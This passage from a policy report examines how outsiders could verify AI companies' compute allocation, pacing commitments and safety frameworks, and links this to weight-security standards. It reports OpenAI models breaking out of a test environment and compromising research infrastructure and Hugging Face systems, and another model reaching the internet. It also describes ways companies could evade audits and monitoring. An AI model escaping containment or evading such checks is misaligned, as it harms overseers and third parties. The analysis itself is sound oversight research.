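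The people who sign the reports would also miss some false ones. Dean and Larsen list deception by executives and conspiracies that the company's leaders don't know about as remaining risks. A company could also follow the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose. They think this is most likely with work done on other companies' chips and capabilities research labeled as something else, so they recommend that each report state explicitly that the company does neither.

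### Do other rules need the same records?

Lifland argues that almost any rule for pacing AI, short of switching off the chips, depends on verified allocation records, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors. Even a rule that only requires safeguards has this weakness, since the company could turn them off on hidden chips. If a company fails to install the safeguards, the regulator has to restrict something until the company complies. Lifland has "medium" confidence in these arguments.

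Three rules from Lifland and colleagues' August plan or Lifland's own list are useful tests. The first would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. An auditor would have to know which model each job runs and whether the job is AI research, and be sure that no chips are missing from the log. The second would require approval before large training runs, so the auditor would have to rule out unapproved runs everywhere. The third would cap risk, perhaps at 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors with employee-level access. The assessors would need to identify the interactions in which AI is automating research.

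As Lifland says, the auditor needs a complete log and a search for hidden compute in all three cases. But none of them requires the company to calculate the percentage of its compute that went to capabilities research, and the nine-month rule could work without distinguishing capabilities from safety at all. Lifland also accepts that public disclosure is not strictly necessary. The argument therefore supports the log and the audit much more strongly than it supports publishing the shares.

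The case for disclosing compute shares also depends on the claim that delaying training runs is not enough. If researchers keep experimenting while a large run waits for approval, they build up better methods that the company has not yet used. Lifland expects a sudden jump in capabilities when approval comes, and China could steal the methods in the meantime. To prevent this, a rule has to slow the experiments, which are numerous and individually small. A regulator would probably struggle to license them one by one, so limiting their total share of compute is more practical.

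The August plan also contains some evidence against the word "required". Lifland and colleagues suggest there that whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify a minimum share of compute for customers, if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, though they still prefer auditors with extensive access. A complete pause would need even less detail, because any work on the chips other than serving customers would be a violation.

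IFP proposes a conditional rule. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company would have an incentive to move compute and staff towards customers, new applications or safety only once it passed a threshold. Nobody would need to enforce a cap before then, but a regulator would need earlier records to tell how much the company had moved. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows" what pacing means, and warns that policymakers will choose a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first. Allocation records are at least a common starting point for several of the candidate rules.

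### The line around capabilities research

Classification is the hardest step, because much AI research serves two purposes. For instance, a method that teaches a model to notice its own mistakes makes the model safer and also more useful for building the next one. Lifland and colleagues expect most research to serve both purposes. The company will also always know more about its projects than the regulator does.

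*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three conditions for a definition. First, restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. Second, the restriction should still have this effect when companies change or relabel their work to escape the definition. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition, even if they disagree about how much a given project helps capabilities.

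A definition that counted everything an AI company does would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield want exemptions anyway, because safety research is useful and giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than exempt work that speeds up AI, and they disregard activities that use very little compute. If the exemptions proved too hard to judge, a regulator could drop the ones for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both.

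Dean and Larsen also count anything with a positive effect on capabilities. They say the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't use its exempt internal compute to gain much capability. Counting so broadly makes cheating harder, but an honest company might well drop a safety project that also improves capabilities, because under a 15% cap the project would compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same allowance.

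The random sample of 30 project descriptions is one defence against relabelling. If 10% of the compute in the non-capabilities category really went to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one such project. At 2%, the chance would be 45% in a single report, rising as reports accumulated. The more serious limitation is that someone still has to recognise the project from its description. Re-running the job would not help, because that can confirm what the code did but not why the company ran it.

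The August plan is meant to avoid the problem by making companies publish the research. It would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for "transparent" safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. Companies would have to publish the code and results from the transparent share, with limited exceptions. An auditor could then check whether the work was published instead of judging each project's purpose. A company that used the transparent share for capabilities research would pay for all of that research and share the benefit with its competitors.

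Publication could also lead a company to keep its best code and algorithms out of the safety experiments for fear of leaking them, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. Lifland and colleagues would therefore begin with a minimum of 5%, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the minimum if the results were good. Their projections assume that the 25% for safety would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% of compute directly on capabilities, so the plan would in effect allow 10% for capabilities.

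Both approaches still require examining the compute that serves customers, because a developer could sell an outside firm access to its model, have the firm use it to generate training data, and buy the data back. The developer's log would show this as ordinary external inference. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data. Dean and Larsen instead count compute used to serve customers as capabilities compute when its results feed into training, which works only if the company records the connection.

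### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic published some figures on its compute two months before the AI Futures Project made its proposal. It released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. The three measurements cover how much AI research AI itself carries out, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

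Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its AI R&D compute went to safety research in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company considers this a conservative estimate. The estimate excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the separate compute that runs safety classifiers. Anthropic also pointed out that safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models, so the percentage does not measure the company's whole effort on safety.

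News outlets disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 gives it as safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as AI-driven research's share of all R&D compute. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic discussed two policies alongside the figures, reserving compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents. The second version fits these policies better, because a regulator would need one percentage for each. The disagreement is a good argument for the standard categories that Dean and Larsen propose.

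Anthropic produced these figures itself, so they are disclosure in the terms of the first section. IT之家 reports that the company called the system a prototype and said that comparisons between companies would still need common methods and independent verification. Anthropic has also promised an outside check, in which evaluators from several outside organisations would monitor measurements such as these, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

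METR's November assessment was an outside review with high access, but it covered the acceleration of research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, to avoid helping other developers, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An audit of compute shares could run into the same problem, although a few percentages reveal less than the records behind them.

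Anthropic's 6% is a share of R&D compute, while the proposal calls for shares of total compute. Converting one into the other requires knowing what fraction of compute goes to R&D. Anthropic partly disclosed this in October, when it filed to go public. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the filing breaks down a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of it went to R&D, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers.

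Together, the two sources allow a rough calculation. If R&D took at least half of the compute and safety took 6% of that, the remaining R&D took at least 47% of the total. Dean and Larsen would probably count most of this as capabilities research, since Anthropic's safety figure excludes mixed work. The company would have to cut that share by about two thirds to comply with a 15% cap. The calculation combines dollars with compute, and data from six months with data from a single week, and some of the remaining R&D may be product work. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, R&D takes 68% of the compute and non-capabilities research takes 4%, so non-capabilities research is also about 6% of R&D.

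A filing for a share sale is close to the channel that Dean and Larsen want, because a company can face legal liability for false statements in it. But it reports costs, which change quickly. Anthropic spent more on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by You's estimate, than it spent on compute in the entire first half. A split of compute published once can be out of date within months, which is why Dean and Larsen propose a report every two weeks.

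It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or other frontier developers publish a comparable breakdown. Ritchie notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company wanted to be "extremely transparent". In December, Ritchie was still asking the leading companies for a much simpler number, the total compute used to train each model.

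## Adoption through a company's safety framework

A safety framework sets out how an AI company will test its models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do if the tests find them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve policies were public by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR lists nine elements that many of them share, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development, but checking the company's compute is not one of the nine.

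A company's safety framework is a natural place to start because the company can add a clause to it much faster than a legislature can pass a law, though the company can also remove the clause just as fast.

### How a clause takes effect

Suppose some of Anthropic's staff wanted an independent auditor to confirm the training compute of every new frontier model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, would have to propose the change. The board would then have to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company. Anthropic would publish the revised policy by the day it took effect.

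The clause would also need a trigger. Most duties in the current policy depend on the calendar or on the company's judgement. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but the 30 days begin only once Anthropic decides this. An audit clause would be harder to delay if its trigger were an event that leaves a record, such as the end of a training run.

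In-house experts draft each Risk Report and ask colleagues to look for gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and development or deployment can go ahead. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other companies' models already pose. An auditor's finding on compute could therefore affect the decision only if it reached the chief executive and the officer before they made it.

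Several provisions make it harder for Anthropic to quietly ignore a clause in its policy. Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches anonymously. It also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though the review does not judge whether the outcomes were good.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could weaken the clause without a formal waiver, because the officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If the audit were described only in a Risk Report, as current practice, Anthropic could drop it and still comply with the policy, provided it reported the change.

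Anthropic has rewritten clauses that it found hard to meet. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy updates page that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It disclosed the delay and extended the interval to six months because it said the shorter one led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated a stricter level of security, it removed some insiders from the list of attackers that this level had to withstand. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and some of the changes made the policy stricter. For example, a change in April gave the trust the power to request an outside review.

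A clause in a company's best-known document may also lack legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but Anthropic addresses that law in a separate compliance document. OpenAI also has two documents. In May 2026 it introduced a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how it meets legal requirements, and left the practices that go beyond them in its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reviews the newer document at least once a year, and that leaders such as the head of safety systems and the general counsel can propose updates. It would help advocates of compute verification to ask which of a company's documents will contain the clause.

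### What the three frameworks require

All three companies once used effective compute to decide when to test a model. This measure counts improvements in algorithms as additional compute, so a model trained with twice the compute of its predecessor, by methods twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute. Anthropic's earlier policy required new tests at a fourfold increase. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Google DeepMind's first, from 2024, aimed for them at every sixfold increase. An auditor who verified the FLOP total would have checked only one of the two factors in effective compute, because the other, the gain in efficiency, was the company's own estimate.

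Later versions rely on capabilities instead.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Capability thresholds, plus a report every three to six months | "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds | "Critical Capability Levels" |
| Compute as a trigger for testing | No | No | No |
| Outside review | Required in narrow circumstances | Intended, at the company's discretion | Intended, at the company's discretion |
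| Duty to have compute verified | None | None | None |

Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether this duty applies, because a model counts as highly capable only if the company concludes that it has reached the policy's threshold for automating AI research. When version 3 of the policy appeared in February 2026, Anthropic believed that none of its models required a review yet, although it was already running pilots. It has since gone further, agreeing in October to an assessment by METR, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

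OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches its High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Google DeepMind defines its capability levels as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. METR lists both companies as having accountability measures, which it defines as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight. Neither company has to obtain a finding from an outside party before it can continue training.

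OpenAI's newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework, does use compute to determine which models it covers. It applies to models that meet the legal definitions in California and the EU, both of which use a FLOP total (10^26 in California). The framework relies on the developer for this figure, so a developer that understated its training compute could keep a model outside the framework.

### The end of Anthropic's promise to halt alone

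Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated the company's original promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to stop, whatever its competitors did.

Version 3 ended that promise. The policy now lists steps that Anthropic plans to take regardless of other companies, and more ambitious steps that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments", though it promises to grade its own progress in public.

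In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) explained that tests had rarely shown clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became visible, but the US government had moved slowly. The company also doubted that one company could build the strongest protections in the old policy without help from governments.

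The policy itself adds that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models.

Critics answered that the old promise had been clear and unconditional. They argued that if Anthropic had meant to halt only when others did, it could have written that from the start, so the new version was a drastic change in substance. Anthropic acknowledges that it is a change. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, though this does not oblige it to pause.

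Other critics reject the collective-action argument. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei hopes instead for a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices to compete for staff and customers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic's example also induces others to race towards superintelligence, and calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

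The collective-action argument is a much weaker reason to avoid compute verification than to avoid halting alone. A developer that halts alone may fall months behind its competitors. One that opens its compute records to an auditor can keep training, though it loses some staff time and accepts some risk of leaks.

### Where compute verification could fit

The most technical way to include compute verification in a safety framework is to require it once a threshold is met. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In the policy's example of the second condition, a normal year brings three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling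 the speed of progress would fit two such years into one, so effective compute would grow by a factor of 81.

Two companies could reach an 81-fold combined gain in compute and algorithmic efficiency in different ways. One might triple its compute while its algorithms became 27 times as efficient, which would suggest that AI was speeding up research. Another might buy 27 times the compute while its algorithms became three times as efficient, the normal rate of improvement. The threshold excludes the second company because its progress came from extra chips. Telling the two companies apart requires a reliable figure for how much compute each one used.

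Here a developer could benefit from overstating its compute, whereas the usual worry in compute verification is understatement. A higher figure would make its algorithms look less improved. If the first company claimed nine times the compute instead of three, its algorithms would appear to have become only nine times as efficient, instead of 27 times. Checking the chip inventory helps catch overstatement, because the claimed chip-hours would have to come from chips that exist.

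Anthropic may face this question soon. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Tadepalli's estimate of AI's contribution is lower and differs mainly in how it accounts for compute. Neither estimate shows whether Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold, because the threshold uses its own baseline. But both depend on compute figures that an auditor could check.

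Verification could also supply evidence for a Risk Report. The policy includes a plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems such as suspicious behaviour by insiders. If those logs recorded the chips and hours of every job, they would contain most of the information in a workload log. The Risk Report must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and an auditor could then use compute accounting to test whether it was complete. If a model used a great deal of research compute but did not appear in the report, Anthropic would need to explain why.

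At present, an outside reviewer would receive the report but not the logs. Reviewers get an almost unredacted copy within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering their questions. Reviewers may not publish proprietary details "such as model architecture, cost, or size", but a reviewer with better access could still publish, for example, that a model's declared compute matched the records to within 5%, without giving the compute figure.

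The last place is in the conditions for a joint slowdown, which appear in an appendix to Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures, and again delay if necessary. It concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether these conditions hold.

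Compute verification would help more with the first condition than with the second. If auditors confirmed that no competitor had used enough compute in a single training run to produce a comparable model, Anthropic would have much better evidence of its lead, although a rival with better algorithms might need less compute. Compute records would provide little evidence about whether a rival's safeguards worked.

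OpenAI also wants a joint slowdown. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among frontier developers, with governments helping to "facilitate monitoring and coordination". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by the website ai-today.org, describes a later proposal by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. Developers would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The proposal does not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

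OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one measure of whether a model has reached a limit. On average, a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. An outsider can measure the perplexity of any model the company provides, and the score reflects improvements in algorithms that a FLOP total would miss. But the company might not provide its best model. To rule that out, the outsider would need compute accounts showing that no other training run could have produced a better one.

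### Checking Anthropic's November commitments

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced two steps Anthropic was taking on its own. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company "will not apply that model to research" meant to make later models more capable. Anthropic had also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Neither step is in the July version of its safety framework. Amodei describes them as steps that "we hope to formalize over time", and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic presents them as experiments.

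The 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require at first. Häggström calculates that if humans were six model generations away from losing control, the waits would add 84 days in total. The delay in pretraining sets Anthropic back more. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

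Anthropic is at the promise stage of adoption for the wait and the practice stage for the delay. Outsiders have checked neither, and would need different records to check each.

An outsider checking the waiting period first has to know when it began. Anthropic could hand over a hash of the finished weights and the log entry for the run on the day training ended. The wording leaves a gap, because a company can use an unfinished version of a model for research while training continues. An auditor could see this in the logs only if they recorded which saved state of the model each internal inference job used, and if the company had committed to hashes of those states during training.

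The auditor would then need a record of every job that ran the new model during the 14 days, including its user, its purpose and any jobs it started. The purpose has to be clear in each case because Parekh reports that safety and security teams may use the model during the wait. Power measurements would help little, since a chip behaves much the same whether it runs the model for a safety test or to design a better model. The auditor would have to read a random sample of transcripts and follow the links to later experiments.

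A dishonest company might log the new model as an older one. An auditor could catch this through sampled re-computation, by running the older model on a sample of the logged inputs and checking that it reproduces the recorded outputs, apart from harmless numerical differences. The auditor would also have to trace text that the new model wrote for permitted work, in case the company later used it as training data.

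The most difficult part would be ruling out small amounts of hidden use. The company in the first section, with 100,000 A100 chips, controls 33.6 million chip-hours in 14 days, so a 6% error would leave about 2 million unexplained. At 10% utilisation, a model with 10^12 parameters could use those chip-hours to generate about 110 billion tokens, enough for some 8,000 AI agents to each write a million tokens a day throughout the 14-day wait. A 6% error might be acceptable in a report on compute shares, but it could make a ban on using one particular model almost meaningless.

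The delay in pretraining is easier to check. A frontier pretraining run uses tens of thousands of connected chips for weeks, so an auditor with a complete workload log and a chip inventory could confirm that no run of that size began before January. Cloud bills alone would be weaker evidence, because Anthropic may have to pay for reserved chips whether or not it trains a model on them.

An outsider could not confirm from the log that Anthropic had planned to start in November. That would require records from before the decision, such as cluster reservations, internal schedules and budget approvals. Without them, a company could present an ordinary technical delay as a sacrifice for safety. Amodei says the purpose is to protect the weights better and improve alignment, and reports that the company moved staff to security and fixed over 18,000 security issues. These would be reasonable uses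 of the time, but they are not evidence of the original date.

An outsider should also ask how Anthropic used the chips during the delay. If the run would have used 50,000 chips, as in the earlier example, a six-week delay frees about 50 million chip-hours. Anthropic could use them to serve customers, for safety research, or for thousands of small capabilities experiments that would make the delayed model better once training began. A compute allocation disclosure covering November to January would show how it used them. Anthropic would not have to publish every number, as long as evaluators working inside the company could see the records and report whether it had kept its promises.

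### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

OpenAI slowed its training after a security failure. During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, its models broke out of their test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then decided case by case which jobs could resume.

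OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. After the pause, the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller training runs continued.

The Preparedness Framework explains only some of this. On 7 August OpenAI determined that a model called Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, so it added monitoring. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was OpenAI's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A judgement about capability led to new safeguards during development, as the framework requires. But the framework does not prescribe a two-week pause, and OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

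An auditor could check part of such a pause from the saved state of the training run. If OpenAI committed to a hash of that state on the first day and resumed from an identical state two weeks later, that run had made no progress in between. A copy of the model could have continued training on other chips, so the auditor would also need records of what those chips were doing. These records are harder to check for reinforcement learning, which looks much like inference.

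OpenAI's new monitoring could provide a second count. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If the log showed 1 million chip-hours of monitoring, the auditor would expect about 5 million chip-hours of monitored inference, and both figures should fall during a pause. The check is crude because OpenAI reports that this percentage varies substantially from job to job, but a large mismatch would be a good reason to look further.

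On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its "aspirational north star" is a safety case, a complete argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. Confirming a run's size and location would fit among the operational practices, because a safety argument about one run gives little assurance if a larger run is going on elsewhere.

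By then OpenAI was in another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, during which it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out rules for research, internal use and public release, which introduce safety cases and require a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training now takes place without a live internet connection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can stop the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order.

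These rules are about containing models and don't require anyone outside OpenAI to verify its compute, but they give the company a reason to build some of the records that verification would need. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a system called Control Room, announced on 9 November, as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". A system that can stop any research job needs an up-to-date list of running jobs, which an auditor could compare with the chips.

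An outsider could also test the 35-second limit without seeing any code or weights, by ordering a halt at a random moment and measuring how quickly network traffic and power use fell. Halting every declared job in one cluster would test whether the list is complete as well, because any chips still working would be running something undeclared.

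## Adoption through security standards

AI companies already pay to protect their model weights, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Several controls that prevent theft also produce evidence about chips and workloads. A company could therefore adopt part of compute verification as a security project if its security standard required that evidence in a form outsiders could check.

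### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed minimum measures for each level, including all the measures for the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures it adds |
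|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Tracking of all network devices, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by several people |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing, logs protected in hardware |
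| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

Experts largely agreed on security levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that reaching level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

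The Security Level 5 Task Force, a project of the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, has worked on that level since March 2025. Two months later, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025) described a group of about 40 people who hoped to make level 5 available to US companies within three years. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a preliminary draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Its target date is 2028 or 2029, and it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

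The draft describes a network with no outside connections, in which "Weight Enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and run only code that the company has tested and signed. It is intended mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, the stage at which supporters of pacing would most want verification. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that on the current path companies will probably automate research before they reach level 5.

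Parts of level 5 may arrive sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a level 5 data centre for running finished models, which companies could build now with proven technology. It recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connections and fixed software make them unsuitable for most other uses. Less demanding standards are also in progress. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included talks on a RAND standard for level 3 and on a government framework for securing AI data centres.

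### Six controls with two uses

| Control | Use for security | Use for verification | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Exposes unknown devices on the network | Sets the total chip-hours a company must explain | Chips at other sites or rented from cloud providers |
| Limits on outgoing data | Make copying the weights take too long | Make it hard to spread one training run over several sites | Evidence of what the chips inside are doing |
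| Logging of privileged access | Shows who used the weights or changed a system | Shows who could have altered the workload log | Chip-hours, purposes, and jobs that never touch protected weights |
| Tamper evidence | Reveals that somebody has opened a chip or rack | Shows that the operator has not altered a chip or sensor | Seals that the auditor applies and inspects |
| Attestation | Confirms a chip's identity and firmware before it receives secrets | Links a record to a real chip running known software | Proof of which job ran, on what data and for how long |
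| Confidential computing | Keeps weights encrypted outside the chip | Lets an auditor's program test weights the auditor can't see | Protection against an operator with physical access |

The limit on outgoing data is the easiest of these to calculate. A model with 10^12 parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes. To make copying it take at least a year, a company must limit outgoing data to about 63 kilobytes per second, which still allows about 1.4 billion tokens of text a day. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work.

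The same limit would let an auditor treat the enclave as separate from other data centres when checking for training. Chips that train a model together exchange updates about as large as the model itself, so at this rate a single uncompressed exchange would take a year. Thiergart and colleagues allow larger transfers on encrypted physical media, and speculate that companies could train across sites by exchanging updates on these media once a day. The auditor would therefore also have to count the drives. The limit does not restrict training inside the enclave, where tens of thousands of chips could complete a frontier run without sending anything out.

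Attestation in the draft comes closer to a workload log. Each chip in an enclave signs a record of the firmware it started with and checks that all other code carries a valid signature before running it. The company must keep a tamper-evident log of these attestation checks. But the company signs its own code, and a signature does not show what the code is for. Training and inference both consist largely of matrix multiplication, so a company could build an undeclared training run from approved operations.

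Security engineers face a similar problem, which they call a composition attack: an attacker combines operations that are harmless separately to smuggle data out. One remedy in the draft is to have the chip's firmware check that operations run in an approved order. This would also help an auditor, but Thiergart and colleagues list whether it is feasible for training and inference as an open question.

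*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE that ties a model's weights to particular hardware. This could help an auditor confirm where the model runs. OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

Confidential computing, which processes data inside a trusted execution environment, had the strongest support among RAND's experts. They overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next strategic step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Commercial chips offered it by March 2026, but it still had gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the ordinary processor beside the AI chip, and the vendors' threat models exclude physical attacks. A company can partly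 compensate with guards and locked doors, but an auditor can't rely on these because the company controls them.

All six controls need some change because security standards are designed to protect the company, whereas verification has to guard against deception by the company. The same seal or signing key can serve both purposes only if the company cannot replace it without the auditor noticing.

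Another gap is that the draft's requirements for attestation, tamper protection and signed code apply to AI chips inside the enclaves, but the experiments that AI models design and run take place elsewhere on the isolated network, with fewer restrictions so that research can move quickly. Lifland wants allocation rules to cover these small, numerous experiments. A company could comply with the draft and still have no attested record of much of its capabilities research.

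### Why security could bring verification in

Verification needs money, staff who understand the company's clusters, and outsiders with permission to examine them. A mature security programme already has all three. RAND's level 3, for example, calls for a well-funded, elite outside team with access to designs and code. A team that tests whether somebody could falsify the chip records could probably also check whether those records are complete.

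Purchasing is another reason to combine the two. Chip makers must design security features into a chip before manufacturing it, so Thiergart and colleagues advise companies to negotiate for these features years in advance and write them into purchase contracts. If a company also wanted its chips to sign a record of each job, it would need to ask for this during the same negotiations or wait for a later generation of chips.

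Security leaders at AI developers have also begun to work with people in the verification field. The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and the head of Lucid Computing, which runs a test bed for verification. They include a note that the people listed do not necessarily endorse the draft's contents.

Companies may nevertheless spend too little on security. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that they bear only a fraction of the harm a compromised AI system could cause, and that a company which invests heavily alone falls behind its competitors. The commercial case for verification is even weaker, because it mainly reassures other people, while security protects an asset the company values. A security team that had to cut costs would probably drop the verification features first. Legal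 duties could strengthen the security budget. For example, Nee describes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* an Illinois requirement to protect model weights from January 2027. But a company can protect its weights without letting anyone check its compute.

Security audits also do not always involve outsiders. In the level 5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the facility. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, and for compute verification it clearly would not.

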